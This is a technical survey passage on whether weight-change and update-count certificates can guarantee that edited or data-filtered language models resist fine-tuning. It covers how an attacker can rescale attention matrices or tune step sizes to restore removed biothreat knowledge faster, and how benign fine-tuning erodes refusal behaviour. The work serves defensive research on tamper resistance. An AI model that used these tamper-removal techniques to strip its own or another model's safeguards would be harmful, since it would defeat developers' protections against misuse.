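Different weights can compute exactly the same function. Suppose a layer $W_1$ feeds straight into a layer $W_2$. Multiplying $W_1$ by a positive number $a$ and dividing $W_2$ by $a$ leaves the product $W_2W_1$, and therefore every output, unchanged. This kind of change is called a reparameterization. SpecDef relies on a more elaborate one, but scaling by a single number is enough to cause problems for certificates.

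The rescaling multiplies every norm, singular value and spectral gap of $W_1$ by $a$, divides those of $W_2$ by $a$, and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. To see how this affects a weight-change certificate, let the first layer before rescaling be the released matrix $\mathrm{diag}(10,0,1)$ from the earlier example, and let the second be the identity. The attacker again wants the output for the key $(0,1,0)$ to be within 0.3 of $(0,3,0)$. The first layer sends this key to zero, so the attacker has to change that layer and may also change the second. If the two changes have norms $e_1$ and $e_2$, the new output has length at most $(1/a+e_2)e_1$, so the attack can succeed only if this bound is at least 2.7. The last column below gives the smallest total change, $\sqrt{e_1^2+e_2^2}$, that satisfies this condition.

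| $a$ | Gap in the first layer | Smallest change to the first layer alone | Smallest change to both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 10 | 27 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 100 | 270 | 2.32 |

As with SpecDef, scaling up the first layer raises the bound from Wedin's theorem without limit, but an attacker who changes both layers never needs a change larger than about 2.32. Scaling down the first layer makes the required change arbitrarily small.

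The attacker can also do that scaling. The certificate of 1.68 for the released weights still holds, because going from $a=1$ to $a=0.01$ is a weight change of size about 172. But the attacker can make this change with one multiplication per weight, without data or updates, and is then only 0.027 away from success. The earlier conversion from distance to updates assumed that only updates move the weights.

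*ElliCE* (2026), a paper on algorithmic recourse (advising people how to change automated decisions about them), gives the same example for two layers with a ReLU between them. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so multiplying its input by $a$ multiplies its output by $a$. The example is a problem for guarantees that let each weight vary within a fixed interval.

Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, contain many pairs of matrices that can be rescaled in opposite directions without changing the model's behavior. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) lists these pairs. For example, an attention layer compares two pieces of text by multiplying one by a query matrix and the other by a key matrix, then taking the dot product of the results. Scaling the query matrix up and the key matrix down by the same factor leaves the dot product unchanged. The value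 and output matrices of an attention layer form another pair, as do two of the matrices in some types of MLP block.

### Rescaling changes the step sizes

In their October 2026 paper on information removal, Rosati and colleagues work out what a linear reparameterization does to gradient descent. Write the rescaled weights as $\theta'=A\theta$, where $A$ is invertible, and suppose that $L(A\theta)=L(\theta)$ for every $\theta$. Differentiating both sides gives $A^\top\nabla L(A\theta)=\nabla L(\theta)$, so the gradient at the rescaled weights is $A^{-\top}\nabla L(\theta)$. The rescaled model follows the usual rule, $\theta'_{t+1}=\theta'_t-\eta\nabla L(\theta'_t)$. Multiplying this by $A^{-1}$ translates it back into the original weights:

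$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta P\,\nabla L(\theta_t),\qquad P=A^{-1}A^{-\top}.$$

The matrix $P$ is a preconditioner, like the one that removed the slow directions in the linear layer. For two layers scaled by $a$ and $1/a$, it divides the first layer's step size by $a^2$ and multiplies the second's by $a^2$. With $a=8$, the first layer's step size is 64 times smaller and the second's is 64 times larger. Fine-tuning the rescaled model with one step size is therefore the same as fine-tuning the original with a separate step size for each layer. An attacker who already sets step sizes layer by layer gains nothing from this rescaling.

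The derivation covers plain gradient descent, full-batch or stochastic, when the attacker trains both layers of the pair. Kim analyzes other optimizers separately. If rescaling makes a matrix $c$ times larger, its gradient becomes $c$ times smaller, but its updates would have to become $c$ times larger for the two models to stay equivalent. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, takes smaller steps when gradients shrink. Adam, AdamW and Lion (which uses only the sign of each entry of its update) take steps of about the same size. None of these optimizers takes larger steps, so the two models do not stay equivalent. Relative to the size of the weights, the enlarged matrix moves $c^2$ times less under gradient descent and $c$ times less under Adam, while its partner moves more by the same factor.

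A two-weight example from Kim shows how large the effect can be. The model outputs $ab$ and the loss is $(ab)^2/2$. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(100,\,0.01)$ both give an output of 1. One Adam update with step size 0.01 lowers every weight by 0.01. The first model's output falls to 0.98, while the second's falls to zero because its smaller weight is now zero.

Rescaling can also make training worse. Kim took a partly trained model with 124 million parameters, unbalanced its matrix pairs, and resumed training with AdamW. The final perplexity was 24.6, versus 20.8 for an untouched copy. Repeatedly rescaling each pair to give both matrices the same Frobenius norm lowered the perplexity to 20.9. So a developer could hinder AdamW by unbalancing the pairs, but an attacker can undo this with a simple formula.

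Imbalance also arises unintentionally during training. In Pythia 410M, a public language model, the query and key norms came to differ by a factor of up to about six. Two models trained on different data may therefore respond differently to the same step size, even if no one rescales them.

### The ceiling on certificates

Suppose a developer bases a certificate on a quantity $\gamma$ that rescaling leaves unchanged, such as accuracy or anything else that depends only on the model's outputs. Every rescaled version of the model then has the same certificate. The certificate has to be correct for all of them, including the one that is fastest to fine-tune. Hence, for a fixed attack $A$,

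$$B(\gamma(\theta))\le\inf_g T_\delta(g\theta;A),$$

where $g\theta$ stands for a version of the model with the same outputs. This is the ceiling of Rosati and colleagues. Unlike the formula for $P$, it holds for any optimizer, because the argument uses only the fact that $\gamma$ stays the same. It doesn't make certificates impossible, since every version might be slow to fine-tune.

This argument doesn't apply to norms and spectral gaps, because rescaling changes them. But an attacker who is allowed to rescale the model before training can turn any version into the one that trains fastest, so the minimum number of updates the attacker needs is the same for all versions. No correct update certificate can exceed that number, however large the released model's spectral gaps are.

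### Zero information and recovery in one update

A model can fail to show knowledge that it still contains, so a stricter requirement is that it contain no information about what the developer removed. Mutual information makes this precise. For two random quantities $Y$ and $Z$, it is

$$I(Y;Z)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid Z),$$

where the entropy $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about $Y$, and $H(Y\mid Z)$ measures the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows $Z$. If $Y$ is a fair coin flip, its entropy is one bit. The mutual information is one bit if $Z$ reveals how the coin landed, and zero if $Z$ is always the same.

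Rosati and colleagues consider the mutual information between the harmful training data and the weights, and between the correct answers and the model's internal representation of the questions. Filtering out all the harmful data before training makes the first quantity zero, as long as nothing else in the training process depends on that data. If the second is zero, no method of predicting answers from the representation can do better than guessing from how common each answer is. Rescaling the weights without changing the representation preserves both quantities, so this limit is the same for the original and rescaled models.

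That ceiling can be as low as one update. Let the input $X$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, let the correct answer be $Y=X$, and let the model output $aX$, with $a=0$ at release. The released model always outputs zero, so its output contains no information about $Y$. Since $X^2=1$, half the squared error is $(a-1)^2/2$ for any set of examples. The gradient at release is $-1$, so one update with step size 1 gives $a=1$ and zero loss.

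The model can also have separate weights for a useful skill, trained only on safe data, that the attack doesn't change. All its weights together then still contain no information about the harmful data. A certificate based only on zero mutual information also applies to this model, so it can't guarantee that an attacker needs more than one update if this attack is among those it covers.

An attack can also fail forever when the information is zero. If the output is $abX$, the weights $(a,b)=(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$ both give a constant output of zero. Gradient descent again succeeds in one update from $(0,1)$, but it never moves from $(0,0)$, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight and both weights are zero.

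Rosati and colleagues also tested zero-information releases on a language model with 160 million parameters. They froze the model and added a small trainable matrix that made the representation zero for every input at release. The versions differed only in the scale $s$ of a frozen matrix. The attack trained the small matrix to sort news articles into four topics. The median time to reach 70% accuracy was one update for $s=1$ and 306 updates for $s=0.02$. For $s=0.015$, no run reached 70% within 500 updates. However, dividing the step size by $s^2$ makes the runs identical for all positive scales, so the slow versions resist only an attacker who doesn't adjust the step size.

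Recovery time can also vary when a model keeps all the information. Rosati and colleagues train a one-weight model on a single harmful example and many safe ones. If the harmful example comes early, later training shrinks its effect on the output, so relearning starts from a higher loss, even though the sign of the weight still reveals the harmful label exactly. However, the order changes recovery time in this model by at most one update if fine-tuning uses the same step size as training.

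So even removing information completely doesn't guarantee that relearning it takes many updates. In the one-update example, the model already receives the useful feature $X$ and lacks only one number, which a single example supplies. A large model learns many useful features from harmless text. In a forum discussion started by O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, one commenter objected that a model might reconstruct filtered knowledge from general physics and chemistry.

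If a fact has been completely removed from a model's weights, an attacker whose data contains no information about it can't restore it with any number of updates, except by luck. Complete removal therefore puts a requirement on the attacker's data, not on the number of updates. This requirement is weak for facts that the model can infer from other information it has.

### What *Deep Ignorance* found

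O'Brien and colleagues tested removal by filtering at a realistic scale. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or word pieces), one on ordinary text and the others on text without documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, or more than 8% of the documents. A milder version used a classifier in the last phase of training to restore documents that the word list had wrongly flagged.

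They measured the effect with the 1,273 multiple-choice questions of WMDP-Bio. Three other language models could answer 405 of them from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the strictly filtered one 34.7%, where guessing gives 25%. Scores on tests of unrelated knowledge hardly changed.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific papers on the filtered topics, which took up to 10,000 updates and about 17 hours on two GPUs. They ran the attack four times, twice on all weights and twice with low-rank adapters. The filtered models improved but stayed below the unfiltered model. A model with circuit breaking, a defense that developers add after training, soon returned to the unfiltered model's level. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also broke that defense but didn't raise the filtered models' scores.

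O'Brien and colleagues describe this as "tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness" and don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. They expect attackers to be limited by data rather than updates, noting that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. In principle, removing information can create the same obstacle, a shortage of data.

### The re-analysis

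Rosati and colleagues rescaled the attention layers of the unfiltered model and the strictly filtered one, multiplying the query matrices by $\alpha$ and dividing the key matrices by $\alpha$. This changed neither model's behavior. They then fine-tuned all the weights by plain gradient descent on WMDP-Bio questions, using four questions per update for 293 updates, and set aside 100 questions for testing.

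| Model | $\alpha$ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Median updates to 60% training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Without rescaling, filtering seems to slow the attack. Rescaling the filtered model removes its disadvantage in training accuracy, and rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction makes it train more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the original results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization" and that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance.

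The experiment shows that a comparison at one scale and one step size can be misleading, but it doesn't justify such a broad conclusion. Training accuracy partly measures how well a model memorizes the attacker's questions. On the test questions, rescaling reduced the filtered model's deficit from 14.7 points to 6.0 but didn't eliminate it. (With 100 questions and three runs, the remaining 6 points could also be noise.)

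The comparison also favors the filtered model's attacker, who gets a helpful rescaling while the unfiltered model's attacker gets none. The ceiling implies that one should compare the fastest version of each model, and the unfiltered model might be faster at some other value of $\alpha$. Slowing the unfiltered model down with $\alpha=1/24$ doesn't make it resistant, since an attacker can reverse that rescaling before training.

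The re-analysis also used a different attack. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers, while the re-analysis trained on the same kind of multiple-choice questions as the test. These questions came from the full set, including the 405 that other models could answer from the answer options alone. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the full set right. A filtered model could therefore improve its score by learning such patterns instead of the biology the filter had removed.

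The results have several limits. The three runs per condition differed only in the order of the training questions. Rosati and colleagues used one step size and one budget, and they restrict their conclusion to these runs and this budget. They checked accuracy every 25 updates, so 125 and 150 updates are only one check apart. They also used plain gradient descent, so the experiment doesn't show how much the same rescaling would help an attacker who uses Adam.

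Rosati and colleagues found a larger effect in BERT-Tiny, a very small language model. They trained it to classify news articles by topic, then removed its ability to tell two of the four topics apart by pushing its representations of articles on those two topics toward its representations of the others. Relearning the distinction took 280 updates, but only 25 when they first multiplied the queries by 32 and divided the keys by 32.

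This comparison comes from a single random seed. Rosati and colleagues tried three step sizes on each version and reported the fastest result, which came from the largest step size in both cases. An even larger step size might have sped up the original version and narrowed the difference.

### Filtering against better-tuned attacks

In *DETER*, a later paper, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with up to about a billion parameters, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They counted how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring each filtered model to the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. They let the attacker use whichever learning rate and schedule got there fastest for each model. This makes the comparison less sensitive to scale than one with a fixed step size, although a single learning rate can't reproduce the effect of every rescaling.

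With filtering alone, the largest model resisted fine-tuning for only 100,000 tokens. Glarou and Jaggi also added occasional updates during pretraining that raise the loss on medical documents. With these updates, the model resisted for 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many but still only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

These figures don't directly contradict the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. The loss on medical papers may fall quickly as a model picks up their vocabulary and style, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested whether its models could answer questions. The models and topics also differ.

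Filtering has shown a similar weakness in protein models. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning on the removed viral proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. This took more compute in larger models, up to the largest tested (3 billion parameters).

O'Brien and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to the October re-analysis. When they released their models, they invited others to look for cases where filtering is less resistant than their experiments suggest. Several of them also contributed to the paper in which Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The disagreement is therefore about how much fine-tuning and data it takes. Settling it for these two models would require repeating the original fine-tuning attack on scientific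 papers with the best rescaling and step sizes for each model.

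## What is lost in going from one layer to a deep network?

So far, the proved bounds on weight change cover only one matrix or two in a row. A language model has hundreds of matrices with nonlinear steps between them. Some of these differences only weaken a certificate, making its bound smaller but still correct. Others invalidate the certificate, because some attacks succeed with a smaller weight change than the bound requires.

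### Routes around the edited layer

In a transformer, each block adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. Later blocks therefore still receive a removed fact's key, even if the edited layer no longer responds to it.

In the worked example, restoring the fact takes a change of at least 2.7 to the edited layer $\mathrm{diag}(10,0,1)$. If a second, unedited layer receives the same key and the network adds the two outputs, an attacker can store the fact in the second layer with a rank-one change of size 2.7, without changing the edited layer. Certificates that bound only the change to the edited layer, including those based on how far its subspaces turn, therefore cannot rule out this attack.

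A weaker certificate still holds for all the layers together. If $L$ layers receive the key and the network adds their outputs, the changes in those outputs must add up to a vector of length at least 2.7. The smallest attack splits this change equally among the layers, so the total weight change has a Frobenius norm of at least $2.7/\sqrt L$, which is 0.48 for 32 layers. Each layer then changes by only 0.084, and Wedin's theorem implies that the attacker can restore the fact while turning the leading plane of the edited layer by at most 5.3°.

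### The price of depth

Layers that follow one another cause a larger loss. If a network multiplies its input $x$ by a chain of matrices and the attacker changes one of them by $E$, the output changes by at most $\|E\|\,\|x\|$ times the product of the other matrices' operator norms. To change the output by $R$, the attacker therefore needs

$$\|E\|\ \ge\ \frac{R}{\|x\|\prod_j\|W_j\|},$$

where the product runs over the unchanged layers.

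A residual block that adds $Wx$ to $x$ can stretch its input by a factor of up to $1+\|W\|$, which is 1.5 if $\|W\|=0.5$. Over 32 such blocks, these factors multiply to $1.5^{32}\approx430{,}000$. Dividing a certificate of 2.7 by this leaves about 0.000006, which is still correct but rules out almost nothing.

The product of the layers' norms is usually far too large a bound, because the network reaches it only if each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose 32 layers alternate between $\mathrm{diag}(1.5,\,0.5)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.5,\,1.5)$. Each layer has norm 1.5, but each pair multiplies every input by 0.75, so the whole chain has norm of about 0.01. The product of the norms overstates this by a factor of about 43 million.

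Real transformers have even larger products. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes models trained with a proved limit on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. With a limit below 10, a model with 145 million parameters correctly predicted 21% of the next tokens in internet text. To match an ordinary model's 39.4%, the limit had to rise to $10^{264}$. Dividing 2.7 by that limit gives a number far below $10^{-45}$, which is roughly the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic.

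A tighter bound has to account for the alignment between layers. *Geometric and Spectral Alignment for Deep Neural Network II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how the leading output directions of one layer overlap with the leading input directions of the next. It proves that small enough changes preserve the pattern of connections between groups of channels if certain gaps and margins are large enough. Those margins must be checked numerically for each network. The resulting certificate covers which channels connect, not what the model can answer, so it doesn't replace the missing bound on behavior.

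### Gaps in trained weight matrices

Even within a single layer, the subspace theorems need a spectral gap, and a matrix of independent random entries has hardly any. By the Marchenko–Pastur law of random matrix theory, the singular values of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of such entries with standard deviation $s$ fill the range from 0 to about $2s\sqrt{4096}=128s$. For $s=0.02$, a plausible value for a language model, the 4,096 singular values lie in a range of width 2.56, so the average gap is about 0.0006.

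Training only partly changes this. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) found that most singular values in a 512-by-512 layer of a small network still followed a modified version of the law after training. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) examined BERT, Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that query matrices had a dense bulk with some larger singular values outside it. In one of Pythia's attention-output matrices, every singular value lay inside the bulk.

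A single fine-tuning update can exceed these gaps. At a step size of 0.00001, Adam moves each weight by about 0.00001. If the signs of the movements were random, the update would have an operator norm of about 0.0013, twice the average gap. If they lined up in a rank-one pattern, the norm would be 0.041. For a group of singular vectors whose boundary lies inside the bulk, the reversed Wedin bound guarantees at most half the gap, or 0.0003. Because a single small update exceeds that, the certificate is useless even though it is correct.

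The guarantee is better if the boundary lies just below the outliers. If the smallest outlier is 5 and the bulk ends at 2.56, rotating the outliers' subspace by 90° requires a change of at least 1.22. This helps the developer only if the removed knowledge depends on that subspace. The outliers also seem to support much of the model's general ability. When Staats and colleagues deleted the largest tenth of the singular values from a fine-tuned BERT, its accuracy on yes/no reading questions fell almost to chance.

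The smallest singular values can matter too. Deleting the smallest tenth of them from BERT before fine-tuning hardly affected its final accuracy, but deleting them afterwards lowered accuracy sharply. Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning relies on the corresponding singular directions. If relearning does the same, some of the knowledge an attacker restores will be in a part of the spectrum where the theorems guarantee very little.

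### New directions from low-rank adapters

Low-rank adapters concentrate their change in a few directions, which makes them more likely to turn the leading subspace. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the relevant result from random matrix theory: a low-rank signal produces an outlier only if it exceeds a threshold. For a rank-one matrix added to a square random one, the threshold is half the upper edge of the bulk, or 1.28 in the example. A rank-one change of Frobenius norm 2 creates a new singular value of about 2.8, outside the bulk. The same Frobenius norm spread evenly over all 4,096 directions has an operator norm of only 0.03. (These thresholds are approximate for trained weights, which can have more very large singular values than the theory assumes, as *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) points out.)

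*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports new singular vectors that fit this account. Shuttleworth and coauthors call a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix an "intruder dimension" if its cosine similarity with every original singular vector is below a chosen threshold. In LLaMA2-7B, adapters of rank up to at least 256 produced intruders among the ten leading vectors. An intruder spread evenly over 4,096 original directions makes an angle of 87° with the span of the ten leading ones, so the leading subspace rotates by nearly the maximum of 90° when it includes such a vector.

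The evidence suggests that the attacker doesn't need this rotation, which is what matters for a certificate. In LLaMA2-7B with a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics, shrinking the largest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size reduced test accuracy by 0.1% and the damage to the model's general language modeling by a third. Full fine-tuning can also learn the same tasks without intruders. These experiments trained models on new tasks and didn't restore removed knowledge, but they are evidence against assuming that every successful attack rotates the leading subspace.

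Full fine-tuning also seems to move the weights further than the new skill requires. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) computed the singular values of the weight change in one matrix of Llama-3.2-3B. Thirty stood out, and the other 3,042 looked like random noise. Keeping only the components that stood out in each matrix preserved 97% of the fine-tuned accuracy on average, over 14 combinations of model and task. A relearning run may therefore move the weights much further than it needs to, so a developer can't certify tamper resistance from the distance the weights moved.

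The discarded part harmed behavior even though its spectrum looked like noise. On benchmarks that fine-tuning had damaged, removing it restored about 81% of the lost accuracy on average. Fine-tuning a Llama model on a pronoun-resolution task had lowered its refusal rate for harmful prompts from 88% to 75.5%, and removing the noise-like part raised it back to 84%.

### A tangent kernel that doesn't stay fixed

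The recovery laws for deep networks in the earlier sections assume the linearized regime, in which the tangent kernel stays constant during fine-tuning. A model with two weights shows what can happen when the kernel changes. Let the output be $ab$, the target 1, and the loss half the squared error. Suppose the developer releases $a=b=0.01$, so the output is almost zero. The tangent kernel is then $a^2+b^2=0.0002$.

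With a fixed kernel, the remaining error would shrink like $e^{-0.0002t}$, where $t$ is training time, meaning the step size multiplied by the number of updates. Reaching an output of 0.9 would take $t\approx11{,}500$. But as the weights grow, so does the kernel. The exact solution for very small steps reaches 0.9 at

$$t=\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.9/0.1}{0.0001/0.9999}\approx5.7.$$

A certificate based on the kernel at release would overstate the required training time by a factor of 2,000. It would be invalid, because tampering could succeed well before the certified time.

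Kernels in larger networks change too, and they seem to change fastest when what the network has learned is changing. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu (2026) divides the kernel's rate of change by the step size times the square of the spectral gap between the dominant and weaker directions of recent weight updates. Xu uses Davis–Kahan to argue that those directions stay stable when the gap is large. The ratio is far below 1 while the loss is on a plateau, around 1 during abrupt changes in what the network has learned, and far above 1 when the network forgets something. The experiments covered models of up to 124 million parameters and didn't include relearning. If relearning is similarly abrupt, the fixed-kernel approximation will fail just when the model recovers the skill.

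### *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*

Theorists have tried to extend the analysis beyond a fixed linear setting. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) use Davis–Kahan to argue that safety training is fragile, not to certify robustness. They ask why harmless fine-tuning damages safety when a random update should almost entirely miss the few directions on which safety depends. In a model with $n$ weights, such an update has only about $d/n$ of its squared length in any fixed $d$-dimensional subspace.

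They define those directions with the Fisher information matrix $F$, which measures how strongly a small movement of the weights changes the model's answer probabilities. The sensitive subspace is the span of the $d$ leading eigenvectors of $F$. Let $P$ be the projection onto it, $g$ the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at release, and $H$ that loss's Hessian. Their "Alignment Instability Condition" has three parts:

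- The $d$ leading eigenvalues of $F$ are at least $\lambda$, and the others add up to at most a small $\varepsilon$.
- The first update almost avoids the sensitive subspace, with $\|Pg\|\le\varepsilon$.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path into that subspace, with $\|F^{1/2}PHg\|\ge\gamma$.

They also assume at first that the released model's answer probabilities are exactly the ideal ones, and an appendix relaxes this.

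For very small steps, the weights follow the path

$$\theta(t)-\theta_0=-tg+\frac{t^2}{2}Hg+O(t^3).$$

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive subspace, but the second term's component there grows in proportion to $t^2$. Near the release point, the damage to safety is roughly half the squared displacement weighted by $F$. Squaring $t^2$ gives the paper's main claim that, early in training, alignment loss grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. With fourth-power growth, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

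The sensitive subspace can itself turn as the weights move, and this is where Davis–Kahan comes in. Springer and colleagues assume that $F$ changes by at most $L_F$ per unit of distance. If $\Lambda$ is the gap between its $d$-th and next eigenvalues, the sine of the rotation is at most

$$\frac{2L_F\|\theta-\theta_0\|}{\Lambda}.$$

They describe the effect as a constant-factor and lower-order correction. But the distance grows like $t$ and so does the bound on the rotation. Their product grows like $t^2$, the same order as the drift into the subspace. The extended theorem therefore subtracts a term $\rho t^2$ from the drift of $\gamma t^2/2$, and it guarantees something only if $\gamma>2\rho$. (The printed condition, $\gamma>\rho$, is too weak.)

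The fourth-power law has a further problem. The approximation of the damage has an error of order $t^3$, which for small $t$ is larger than $t^4$, so the proof doesn't establish the law. A two-weight example shows that the law can fail. Let the model's answer be a random number with variance 1 and mean

$$m=y+\frac{y^2}{2}-\frac{x^2}{2},$$

and let the fine-tuning loss be $-x-xy$. At the release point $(0,0)$, the sensitive direction is $y$, the first update moves only $x$, and the coupling $\gamma$ is 1. All three conditions hold with $\varepsilon=0$. Fine-tuning then moves $x$ at speed $1+y$ and $y$ at speed $x$, so $m$ changes at the rate

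$$(1+y)\,x-x\,(1+y)=0.$$

The path bends toward the direction that was originally sensitive, but the sensitive direction turns at the same rate and the model's answers never change. Curvature can therefore cause damage that isn't visible in the first gradient, but the three conditions don't guarantee it.

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* gives some evidence for the mechanism itself. Researchers fine-tuned Pythia-70M and then resumed training on ordinary pretraining data, which tends to erase the fine-tuned behavior. They split the damage at each update into a part due to the gradient and a part due to curvature. The curvature part mattered more when the fine-tuning data had contained less ordinary text, and it could erase the behavior even when the fine-tuning and pretraining gradients didn't conflict.

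### What the experiments on alignment collapse measured

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two models on seven datasets. An AI judge then scored the models' answers to 520 harmful prompts on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The results for LLaMA-3.2-3B follow.

| Fine-tuning data | Full fine-tuning | Low-rank adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions | 1.76 | 1.31 |
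| 100 mathematics problems | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 instructions selected to break safety | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.51 | 4.89 |

They report that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the adapters left this model's score essentially unchanged, at 1.10 compared with 1.11.

They also computed an overlap score for each run, which is the squared weight change weighted by an estimate of $F$. After full fine-tuning, the score separated the harmful and bad-advice datasets from the harmless ones, but it didn't clearly pick out the instructions selected to break safety. For adapters, it tracked harmfulness poorly, and Springer and colleagues suspect intruder dimensions are the reason. Computing the score requires the finished weight change, so a developer can do it before testing a fine-tuned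 model but not before fine-tuning.

None of this tests the fourth-power law, because the scores were measured only at the end of training and the coupling $\gamma$ was not calculated, as it requires too much compute. The evidence for a low-dimensional sensitive subspace is also weaker than it looks. The estimate of $F$ for each matrix has 4,096 dimensions but uses gradients from only 100 answers. With one gradient per answer, as in the paper's definition, its rank can't exceed 100, regardless of the model.

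### The spillover theorem

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues treat a moving kernel more carefully in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*. They study spillover, the change that fine-tuning on a few examples causes in a model's outputs on other inputs. Their lower bound holds for nonlinear models under explicit conditions.

Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on the fine-tuning examples with respect to the weights. Its largest and smallest singular values at release are $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$, and $r_0$ is the list of initial errors on those examples. The rows of $J$ span the tangent space, which contains the first gradient update. The overlap $\omega$ is the smallest root-mean-square change in the other outputs, to first order, that a movement of length 1 within this space can cause. In slightly simplified notation, the theorem states that

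$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,\|f_{\hat\theta}(x)-f_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2\ \ge\ c\left(\frac{\omega\,\|r_0\|}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2,$$

where $\hat\theta$ stands for the fine-tuned weights, the average runs over the other inputs, and $c$ is a universal constant.

The proof first shows that the weights must move by at least $\|r_0\|/(2\sigma_{\max})$ to fit the examples. The tangent space turns as they move, but the part of the total movement outside the original tangent space is at most proportional to $\|r_0\|^2$. When $\|r_0\|$ is small, most of the movement therefore stays inside the original space, where the overlap forces other outputs to change. Finally, the proof shows that the nonlinear error is too small to cancel this change.

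All of this takes place inside a ball around the released weights. The attacker or user must run plain gradient descent on a squared loss with a small enough step size, and there must be few enough examples for $\sigma_{\min}$ to be positive. Within the ball, the derivatives may change by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance, $\beta$ for the fine-tuning examples and a similar constant for the other inputs. The initial errors must also be small. One of several such conditions is

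$$\|r_0\|\le c\,\frac{\sigma_{\min}^3}{\beta\,\sigma_{\max}}.$$

The two-weight model with output $ab$ is far from meeting this condition. It has $\sigma_{\min}=\sigma_{\max}=0.014$ and $\beta=1$, so the condition allows an error of at most 0.0002 times a small constant, but the actual error is about 1. If a developer slows relearning by making the derivatives small, the theorem no longer applies to the model.

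When the conditions do hold, they help the attacker. The same analysis shows that the errors on the fine-tuning examples shrink exponentially, so a certain number of updates is enough to fit those examples. The spillover bound could still matter under the standard that requires an attack to preserve the model's general capability. But it limits only how much the other outputs change, not whether they get worse, and it weakens as the number of fine-tuning examples grows.

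Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on small models with synthetic data, varying how many of six directions the fine-tuning inputs shared with the other inputs. In a model with one attention layer, average spillover rose from 0.006 with no shared directions to 0.149 with all six shared. Penalizing weight changes made them smaller but didn't prevent the spillover. These runs used Adam, which the theorem doesn't cover, and it is unknown whether the bound is useful for a large language model.

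### Bounds that hold in a ball of weights

The first step of the spillover proof can be turned into a certificate that doesn't depend on the attacker's optimizer. Let $\sigma$ be the operator norm of the derivatives at release for the outputs that an attack has to change, and let $R$ be the size of the change it needs. If the derivatives change by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, then moving the weights by $D$ changes those outputs by at most $\sigma D+\beta D^2/2$. An attack that stays in the ball where $\beta$ is valid therefore needs

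$$D\ \ge\ \frac{\sqrt{\sigma^2+2\beta R}-\sigma}{\beta}.$$

An attack that leaves the ball changes the weights by at least the ball's radius, so the smaller of the two distances is a weight-change certificate. The certificate covers all the weights jointly, including those in unedited layers, and does not require a spectral gap.

In the two-weight model, raising the output to 0.9 requires $R\approx0.9$, and the formula gives $D\ge1.33$. This bound is exactly the distance to the nearest weights that reach 0.9. In the linearized model, that distance would be 64.

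With plain gradient descent in very small steps, the same constants also limit speed. At distance $D$ from release, the weights move no faster than $(\sigma+\beta D)\|r_0\|$, so covering that distance takes a training time of at least

$$t\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\beta\|r_0\|}\ln\left(1+\frac{\beta D}{\sigma}\right).$$

For the two-weight model, this lower bound on training time is 4.6, not far below the true 5.7. The derivatives at release appear only inside a logarithm, so making them ten times smaller adds 2.3 to the bound. The attacker can also choose the step size, which determines how many updates that training time takes.

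The limit $\beta$ on how fast the derivatives change is difficult to establish because it has to hold everywhere in the ball. For a deep network, the obvious way to prove such a limit is to multiply layer norms, which brings back the depth factor. If that made $\beta$ too large by a factor of 430,000, the certificate for the two-weight model would fall from 1.33 to 0.002. Measuring the derivatives at sampled points gives more realistic values but can miss the places where they change fastest. If $\beta$ were underestimated as 0.25, the formula would give a certified distance of 2.6, almost twice what an attacker needs.

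## How do edited models fare when they are fine-tuned in practice?

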